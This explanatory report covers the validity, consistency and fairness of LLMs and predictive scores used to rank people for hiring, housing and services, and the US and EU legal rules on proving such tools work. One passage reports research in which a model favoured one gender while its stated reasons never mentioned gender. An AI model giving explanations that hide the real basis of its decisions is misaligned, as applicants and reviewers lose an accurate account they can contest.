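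Compression does the most harm when an institution treats the typical outcome as a fact about the person. An applicant who left school early and later returned may get a low score because most people with a similar start did not go back. An employer can check for this by asking for probabilities instead of verdicts and comparing them with actual outcomes, separately for people with unusual histories. It would need known outcomes for enough of these people to tell a cautious forecast from a wrong one.

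## From a prediction to a decision

Even a well-calibrated probability of what will happen to a person isn't enough for an institution to decide what to do, because a good decision depends on what the institution can change.

### Risk and benefit

Suppose a city can help 100 families with rent and budgeting for a year. It has 300 applicant families in three groups of 100, and a score that exactly predicts the risk that a family in each group will lose its home.

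| Group of 100 families | Lose their home without help | Lose their home with help | Homes saved by helping all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Middle risk | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Lowest risk | 10 | 4 | 6 |

If the city helps the highest-risk families, it saves 4 homes. Helping the middle group would save 25, and drawing lots among all 300 families would save about 12 on average. A more accurate score wouldn't help, because this one already has no errors. The highest-risk families may owe too much for this kind of help to make a difference.

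In the notation used earlier, the score estimates risk, E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help. The city needs an estimate of the benefit, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], where Y(1) is the outcome with help. Liu, Raji and colleagues explain that a forecast is enough when the effect of acting is already known. Someone who knows what an umbrella does needs only a forecast of rain to decide whether to take one. But a doctor considering a drug has to know what it will do for this patient, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it.

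Real programs can have the same problem as the city. US unemployment offices have scored claimants from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment services. Liu and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Black and others, which found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

With an LLM, an agency can ask which family would benefit most from help, instead of which is at highest risk, without training a new model. This doesn't remove the problem, because the answer is still a guess until someone compares similar families with and without help, preferably in a randomized trial.

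### Finding the people who are worst off

An agency may still choose to help the families at highest risk because it believes the worst-off should come first. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be strong moral reasons for this, and note that risk is much easier to estimate than benefit. Even then, a better prediction may not be the best way to reach those families.

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare better prediction with assessing more people. In their model, an agency wants to find the worst-off share β of a population. Its caseworkers can assess a share α, so they assess the people with the worst predicted outcomes. The value of the system is the share of the worst-off that they reach:

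V = P(predicted outcome in the lowest α | actual outcome in the lowest β)

If outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, V depends only on α, β and R². The table applies the formula to an agency looking for the worst-off 20%.

| | R² | Share of people assessed | Share of the worst-off reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.25 | 20% | 44% |
| Better predictions | 0.45 | 20% | 54% |
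| More assessments | 0.25 | 40% | 69% |

Doubling the number of assessments is expensive, but raising R² from 0.25 to 0.45 may be impossible, given how poorly even the best models predict most life outcomes. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that assessing more people usually helps more than improving prediction, except when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation. The pattern also held in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Their measure counts no harm from assessing someone who turns out not to need help, which is reasonable for an offer of support but not for a fraud investigation.

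A language model might therefore help an agency more by conducting first interviews cheaply than by predicting slightly better, if the interviews are good enough to replace some of the caseworkers' assessments.

Waiting for better information also has a downside. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) presents a mathematical model of an agency that learns more about each person over time. Meanwhile, the people at highest risk tend to be the first to lose their home or drop out of school, and those who remain are more alike and harder to rank. The agency's ranking can therefore get worse even as its prediction for each person improves, especially when risks were very unequal at the start.

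### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose an LLM screener picks 200 of 1,000 applicants, the employer hires them all, and 160 (80%) do well. If 80% of the rejected applicants would also have done well, the screener did no better than random selection. The employer can't check this because it only sees how the people it hired perform. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where past decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed.

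The problem is worse for a conventional model, which also learns from these records. If it wrongly gives career changers low scores, the employer hires few of them, and the next version has few examples that could correct the mistake. An LLM that never trained on the employer's outcomes avoids this loop. But the employer still can't check whether the LLM's rejections were right, and later fine-tuning the model on the people it hired would create the same loop.

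Decisions can also change outcomes. If an agency rates a family as high-risk and visits more often, its staff will probably record more problems. An LLM given the file a year later will then be working from a longer list of concerns, partly because of the earlier rating. This can affect its score even if it wasn't trained on local data. Services can distort the record in the other direction, as in the earlier example of families that looked low-risk after receiving them.

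Liu and colleagues explain that measuring the effect of a decision requires every kind of person to have some chance of each possible decision. An employer could interview a small random sample of the applicants its screener rejects, and hire some of them. This takes time and will probably lead to a few bad hires, but without it the employer sees only the unsuitable applicants the screener accepted, not the good ones it rejected.

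### The human alternative

Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, argues that predictive tools should be compared with people, who are inconsistent and biased in ways that are hard to correct. Critics often compare the tools with an ideal decision instead. He points out that researchers found the bias in the care-management algorithm and largely fixed it, which is much harder to do with human judgment. He is responding to *AI Snake Oil*, a book by Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the seven critiques. They suggest replacing some predictions with partial lotteries, which Inzlicht rejects as arbitrary. In the housing example, though, a lottery did better than a perfect forecast of the wrong quantity.

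Decades of evidence support Inzlicht's general point. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical rules that used the same information. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews this research. One of the earliest rules, from 1928, gave parole applicants in Illinois a point for each of 21 favorable factors, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five.

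Recht also describes two later reviews. In one, which covered 136 predictions, statistical rules were more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46%, the two methods were close in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In the other, which covered 48 predictions, statistical rules did better in 52% and clinicians in 10%.

Recht argues that the rules win almost by definition, because the studies judge predictions by their average accuracy. Suppose 30% of people with a certain record reoffend, so q = 0.3. If a forecaster gives each of them a probability p, the average squared error is:

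q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The best forecast is therefore the group's rate, p = 0.3, which gives an error of 0.21. A psychiatrist who says 10% for half of these people and 50% for the other half, with no information to separate them, is right on average but has an error of 0.25, the same as saying 50% for everyone. A rule that counts past cases avoids this extra error, as long as future cases resemble past ones.

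People can still predict better than a rule when they have information it doesn't use. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they make such exceptions. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) offers a way to find where exceptions help. The method groups cases that no algorithm in a chosen class can tell apart, then checks whether experts' opinions still track the outcomes within each group. In a chest X-ray task, algorithms matched or beat the physicians on average, but the physicians' judgment could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients.

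Predictive tools don't always predict better than people. In a 2018 study of the COMPAS tool, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed short descriptions of real defendants to people recruited online and asked them whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The pooled answers were right for 67% of defendants, while COMPAS was right for 65%. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well. Pooling cancels out much of the random variation between people, so this result fits Recht's argument.

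Meehl's evidence doesn't automatically carry over to LLMs. The rules that beat clinicians were based on counts of what had happened to similar people, and an LLM grading files against written criteria has no such counts for the local population. But it can read about the broken leg in a note, which those rules couldn't. The institution has to check by counting whether the LLM then adjusts its forecast by the right amount, as Meehl proposed for clinicians.

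### Repeated runs of the same model

Unlike a formula, an LLM may give different answers when given the same information twice, because it usually picks each word partly at random. This can add the same kind of error as the psychiatrist's varying forecasts.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) scored 572 CVs seven times with identical prompts. The shortlist changed by up to 18% between runs for GPT-6.1 Sol and up to 30% for GPT-6 Luna, both recent OpenAI models. This was partly because these models scored on coarse scales, which left many applicants tied at the cutoff. Users couldn't reduce the randomness, because models that reason before answering accept only the default setting for it. Two other systems in the study, JEV and Laya, were nearly or completely consistent.

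Other tasks give steadier results. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), an LLM read 11,020 comments from event attendees and predicted the rating each person gave the event. Across three runs, 81% of the predictions were identical, and nearly all the rest differed by one point. But the predictions matched the actual ratings only about 67% of the time, so most of the errors recurred from run to run. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that the consistency of chatbots' résumé ratings varied dramatically between models.

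An institution can reduce random variation by averaging several runs. In the parole example, averaging four independent forecasts would cut the extra error from 0.04 to 0.01. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake the model makes every time, and it multiplies the cost.

### Ranking people for housing

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs on deciding which homeless households should get scarce long-term housing, a decision US cities make constantly. The study used real questionnaires from St. Louis, where caseworkers have two official scores to guide them. One, the VI-SPDAT, adds up points for answers about health, housing history and similar matters.

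The questionnaires were confidential, so the researchers used two small models that could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. They proceeded in three steps:

1. The LLM compared about 40% of all possible pairs of households and chose one from each pair for housing.
2. A standard method combined these choices into a full ranking, in which a household rises by winning comparisons, especially against others that also win.
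3. The researchers repeated the whole process and compared the two rankings.

The agreement figures in the table are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The AUC measures how well a ranking predicted which households had received intensive housing help.

| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 325 | 698 | 561 |
| Agreement between two Llama runs | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
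| Agreement between two DeepSeek runs | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| AUC, VI-SPDAT | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| AUC, Llama (two runs) | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.53 |

A household's place in the queue would have depended heavily on which run the city used. The questions that seemed to matter most also changed between runs, and they sometimes included ones the household hadn't answered.

The LLM rankings had almost no relationship to the official scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. This is weaker evidence against the models than their inconsistency. The prompt described the two kinds of housing and asked which household to prioritize, but didn't say that the city puts the most vulnerable first, so a model could reasonably have ranked households to serve another goal. The VI-SPDAT is also a doubtful standard, since Liu and colleagues report that its developer has said cities should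 phase it out. These two problems could account for the low correlations, but not for the inconsistency within a single model.

Larger models were steadier. The researchers gave eight others, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten published pairs of households, ten times each, and the models mostly made the same choice each time. But from one pair to the next, they switched between favoring the household in greater need and the one with better prospects, as members of the public had done in an earlier experiment. These models are all old now, and nobody seems to have repeated the full ranking with a current one. The shortlist results for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna suggest that some of the instability remains.

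### When every employer rejects the same people

A biased or erratic manager can reject an applicant for one job, but if many employers use the same model, one mistake can lead all of them to reject the applicant. Researchers call this reliance on a shared model algorithmic monoculture.

The best real-world evidence predates LLMs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on online games. The average rejection rate across positions was about 42%. If decisions were independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, and about 0.02% of those who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. One reason is that pymetrics stored people's game results and reused them for up to 330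 days.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, whose rejections overlapped about as much as chance would predict. The comparison is less telling than it looks, because the invented résumés were designed to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Good human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak applicants, so agreement is harmful only when it reflects shared mistakes.

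LLMs do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while chance would produce 33%. Errors were more similar between more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 LLMs score résumés and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each chose a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers had selected applicants independently of each other, 0.3% would have gotten none. Some of the excluded applicants were probably poor matches for the job.

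The simulation also suggests that monoculture isn't purely harmful. When each employer has one job to fill, a shared ranking doesn't reduce the number of people hired. The top applicants get several offers and can choose among them. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when all employers used the same LLM, but multiplied it by seven when employers chose at random. So a shared model reduces the advantage of people with time to apply everywhere, though it is still bad for anyone it wrongly ranks last.

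In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) traced some of this agreement to post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. They asked ten LLMs from different companies to choose between two applicants, both before and after post-training. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other person more than half the time. Post-training raised the share of applicants excluded from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models became better at judging qualifications and so agreed more often. But it also made eight of the ten models less favorable to older applicants. After post-training, 20.1% of applicants over 45 were excluded, compared with 14.5% of those under 35.

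These were mid-sized downloadable models reading short profiles. Employers would use different prompts and criteria, which might make their decisions less alike. Still, an employer that tests only its own screener can't detect the problem, because that requires comparing decisions across employers.

### Reasons and appeals

Older tools often gave people a number and no explanation. An LLM can easily write a reason for every decision, which could make decisions easier to challenge. For example, an applicant who is rejected for having no nursing license, but does have one, can send it in.

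The reason an LLM gives for a decision may not be the real one. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out something that influenced the decision, from unsound ones, which cite something that didn't. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives an example of an incomplete explanation from GPT-3.5, an older model. When choosing between a man and a woman for a job, the model chose the woman more than twice as often as the man. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders, it still preferred the one now described as a woman about 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender.

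An applicant who rebuts the stated reason may therefore not change the decision. An institution can test for this by correcting the disputed fact and running the case again. It should run both versions several times, since a single new result might differ by chance. Comparing the results shows whether the fact affected the decision, whatever the stated reason was. This is easier than asking a human interviewer to judge the same person afresh.

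Explanations can also be unequal. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two equally qualified applicants whom a system rejects. One learns that the role needs leadership experience and that they could reapply with more of it, while the other learns only that they don't meet the requirements. Comparing only the decisions would show no difference, but only the first applicant has something to contest or improve.

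### What human reviewers do with a recommendation

Many institutions promise that a person makes the final decision. That protects people only if the reviewer notices and corrects the model's mistakes, and the available experiments give reason to doubt that reviewers do.

*BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people chose between job candidates. Without AI, they chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When a racially biased AI made recommendations, they picked the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time. In this case, human review did little to remove the AI's bias, which carried over into the reviewers' own choices.

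Recommendations can also change what reviewers are trying to achieve. Pokharel and colleagues describe the earlier experiment on housing, in which 458 members of the public chose between pairs of households. Seeing predicted risks, which didn't specify a goal to pursue, moved undecided participants toward helping households with better prospects and strengthened the others' existing leanings.

Experienced staff sometimes ignore the tool instead. Liu and colleagues cite a large trial that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending the most effective employment program for each jobseeker. Most ignored it, although it estimated benefit and not just risk. The doctors who reviewed patients for the care-management program corrected little of the algorithm's bias.

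These experiments used different tools and different people, so they don't show how often a reviewer will follow a current LLM. An institution can measure that by having some reviewers decide before they see the recommendation and others after, then comparing both groups' decisions with later outcomes. It can also use the method of Alur and colleagues to send reviewers the cases where their judgment improves the prediction. In Alur and colleagues' tests, these included cases on which several algorithms agreed, so sending reviewers only the cases on which models disagree could miss them.

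## What evidence of validity the law requires

US federal law only sometimes requires an employer to have evidence that its screener picks good workers. This rule comes from the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a job requirement that disproportionately excludes minority candidates can be illegal even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a power company had required a high school diploma and passing test scores for certain jobs without showing that either related to the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, in 1991.

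Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, outlines how a disparate impact case proceeds. The applicants must first show that a specific practice causes a significant gap between groups. Under Title VII, the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

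An employer has to prove that a tool is valid only after someone has shown a gap in selection rates between groups. A screener that picked applicants at random would produce no lasting gap, so the employer would never have to show that it worked.

### The Uniform Guidelines

Since 1978, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have described what counts as proof of validity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted them with other federal agencies. They include a rough test for gaps in selection rates, which divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a screener advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as a gap, and the employer then has to validate the screener or change its process to remove the gap.

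An audit that swaps names can't replace this comparison, because it would miss a penalty for career breaks.

The Guidelines accept three kinds of validation:

- Criterion-related validation shows statistically that people with higher scores do better at the job.
- Content validation shows that the test is a representative sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist.
- Construct validation shows that the test measures a trait, and that the trait matters for the job.

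A seller's reputation, marketing and testimonials don't count as evidence of validity. An employer can rely on a study done elsewhere only if the jobs are similar enough.

### Validating a general LLM

Suppose the airline pastes its job description for flight attendants into a general LLM and asks it to grade each application from 1 to 10. The LLM's supplier has probably never studied flight attendants, so the airline needs its own evidence of validity.

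For criterion-related validation, the airline has to compare the grades with later job performance, and the Guidelines ordinarily require the relationship to be statistically significant at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the airline needs performance ratings for about 85 people if the true correlation is 0.3, and about 194 if it is 0.2. A large airline could collect that many ratings, but a company that hires five people a year could not.

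Content validation needs no performance ratings, but it has to start from an analysis of the work, because the job description may be out of date. The airline then has to show that its criteria cover important parts of the job and that the LLM grades applicants on those criteria. Résumé pairs like those of Castleman and colleagues could help show how the LLM grades. The freelance-hiring model would have trouble meeting this requirement, because it penalized newcomers to the platform although no client had asked for platform experience. Content validation suits a live coding task much better than a trait such as judgment or leadership. The Guidelines don't allow it for such traits, so the airline couldn't use it for "calm under pressure".

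For "calm under pressure", the airline would need construct validation. It would have to show that calm matters for the work, that the LLM's grades measure calm rather than something else, such as confident writing, and, again with performance data, that calmer attendants do the job better. The Guidelines warn that construct validation takes a series of studies. When a prompt takes only ten minutes to write, few employers are likely to attempt those studies.

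The supplier may then replace the model. The Guidelines contain no rule about software versions and leave it to judgment when a study is out of date. The airline might compare the two versions' grades, but even close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the old grades have a correlation of a with performance and b with the new grades, the new grades' correlation with performance must lie between

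ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, this range runs from −0.15 to 0.69. The extremes are unlikely, but agreement between versions can't rule out a large loss of validity.

If the airline kept the old applications and performance ratings, it can run a better check within a day by having the new version grade the same applications and recalculating the correlation. For content validation, the airline would have to repeat its tests of the LLM's grading, but its job analysis would still be valid if the job hadn't changed.

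### Matching claims to evidence

Sellers' tests of their systems often fall well short of validation. Zhao and Wei sort such tests into six levels by what they examine, from a single document to the outcome of hiring, and match each level to the strongest claim it can support. A broader claim needs new evidence. The table illustrates the levels with examples from hiring.

| What the test examines | Example | What a good result can show |
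|---|---|---|
| Document | Compare the extracted facts with the application | The system reads applications accurately |
| Pair (one applicant and one job) | Compare its grade with an expert's | It judges the stated requirements as the expert does |
| List | Check whether applicants known to be qualified reach the shortlist | It finds the qualified people in that pool |
| Case | Trace each statement in a report back to the person's file | Its reasons rest on evidence in the file |
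| Trajectory | Review each step the agent took, including messages it sent | It completes the process without unsafe actions |
| Outcome | Follow people after the decision | The people it selected did well |

Even a good outcome does not show that the system caused it. For that, the employer needs a suitable comparison, such as random assignment.

Criterion-related validation requires evidence at the outcome level. Content validation can draw on the earlier levels, but no test of the LLM can replace an analysis of the job. An agent that completes every screening without an error may still select the wrong people, and Zhao and Wei warn against treating task success as proof of valid selection. The micro1 experiments reached the outcome level, but the outcome they used was another interview rather than job performance.

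### Whether the Guidelines still stand

The federal government is trying to withdraw the Guidelines. In an opinion dated June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The EEOC had asked for the opinion.

The opinion would greatly lighten the employer's burden. According to Knappenberger, an employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Tests would count as job-related by default, and applicants would have to prove that the challenged practice itself caused the gap. An LLM prompted with a job description would probably meet this standard without any validation study.

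But the opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still lose disparate-impact cases, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 14 states responded in September by reaffirming the doctrine under state and federal law.

The Guidelines appear to be still in force for private employers in December 2026, but a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that a rule that took effect on July 31 removed references to the Guidelines from the personnel regulations for the federal government's own hiring, although agencies still have to use job-related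 procedures. Rescinding the Guidelines would not repeal Title VII, so employers would still have to justify a practice that causes a gap, but they would have less guidance about what counts as proof.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over automated screening has not yet tested whether the tools work. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

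The main rulings so far concern who can be sued. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that in July 2024 the court allowed the disparate-impact claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent, but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains that these claims could proceed, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from California. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so neither ruling is a finding that Workday's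 tools are biased or invalid.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Workday argues that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people.

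Even a victory for the age group might not produce much evidence of validity. The Uniform Guidelines don't cover age discrimination, and in an age case an employer can defend a practice as a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to show than business necessity. The plaintiffs also can't see Workday's own bias tests. In May 2026, a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

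The tools in dispute in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* may not be LLMs. The May 2025 order describes one of them, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application and rates the match from "low" to "strong". Neither that description nor Bot Mutiny's account of the November filings mentions an LLM. But the theory that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent doesn't depend on the technology, so it could apply equally to a company that sells an LLM screener.

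### Kistler v. Eightfold

A lawsuit filed in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, another recruitment software company, does involve an alleged LLM. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, filed by Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, alleges that Eightfold gathers data about applicants from outside sources, runs it through a "proprietary Large Language Model", and scores each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5. The complaint quotes company material that describes "deep learning AI" and more than 1.5 billion data points. These descriptions don't make clear whether the system resembles a general chatbot.

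The plaintiffs argue that the scores are consumer reports, like credit reports and background checks, and that Eightfold has to follow a 1970 law on such reports. They don't allege discrimination. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

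If the plaintiffs' theory succeeds, applicants would gain notice, access to their reports and a way to dispute errors. The 1970 law also requires reasonable procedures to keep the information in a report accurate. An applicant could correct a wrong employment date, but Eightfold would not necessarily have to show that people who score 4 do better work than people who score 2.

### Audits in New York and accuracy in Europe

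Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent bias audit of any automated tool that an employer uses to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice. An LLM that scores applicants can fall under this law. Mills reports that the city issued its first real fines in 2026, after state auditors called its enforcement ineffective, and that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

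The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, like the 30% and 21% in the earlier example. It doesn't cover age or disability. The law sets no ratio that a tool has to reach and requires no evidence of validity, so a screener that picked people at random would do very well in the audit, because it would select each group at about the same rate.

Since October 1, 2026, employers in Connecticut haven't been able to use AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). This rule keeps employers responsible for their tools, but doesn't by itself require them to validate those tools.

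The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to show that a tool works. Its high-risk category includes systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, assess eligibility for public benefits, or triage emergency patients. Providers must test these systems against metrics chosen in advance, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and state that accuracy in the instructions. They must also document their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure, which is close to a requirement to consider construct validity. Unlike the US rules, these duties apply even when there is no gap between groups.

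But the Act doesn't define accuracy as predicting job performance, so a provider could perhaps report only how often its LLM agrees with recruiters. Providers of hiring tools can also assess their own compliance, without an outside examiner. Employers have to assign people to oversee the system and tell applicants about it. An employer that turns a general LLM into a résumé screener may count as the screener's provider under the Act and take on the testing duties. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned for the change in the original one.

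These duties don't yet apply to hiring tools. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

### Clinical triage software

The rules for clinical triage software depend largely on whether it counts as a medical device. In the United States, the maker of a device that needs review has to show the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The agency can also approve planned changes to an AI model in advance, so the maker doesn't need a new review for each one. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify for that exemption,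 but a general chatbot may fall outside the device rules if its maker doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment. In the EU, medical devices need a clinical evaluation as well as meeting the AI Act's requirements. Neither approach guarantees that a tool will work at a particular hospital, so local tests such as Michigan's study of the Epic sepsis model are still necessary.
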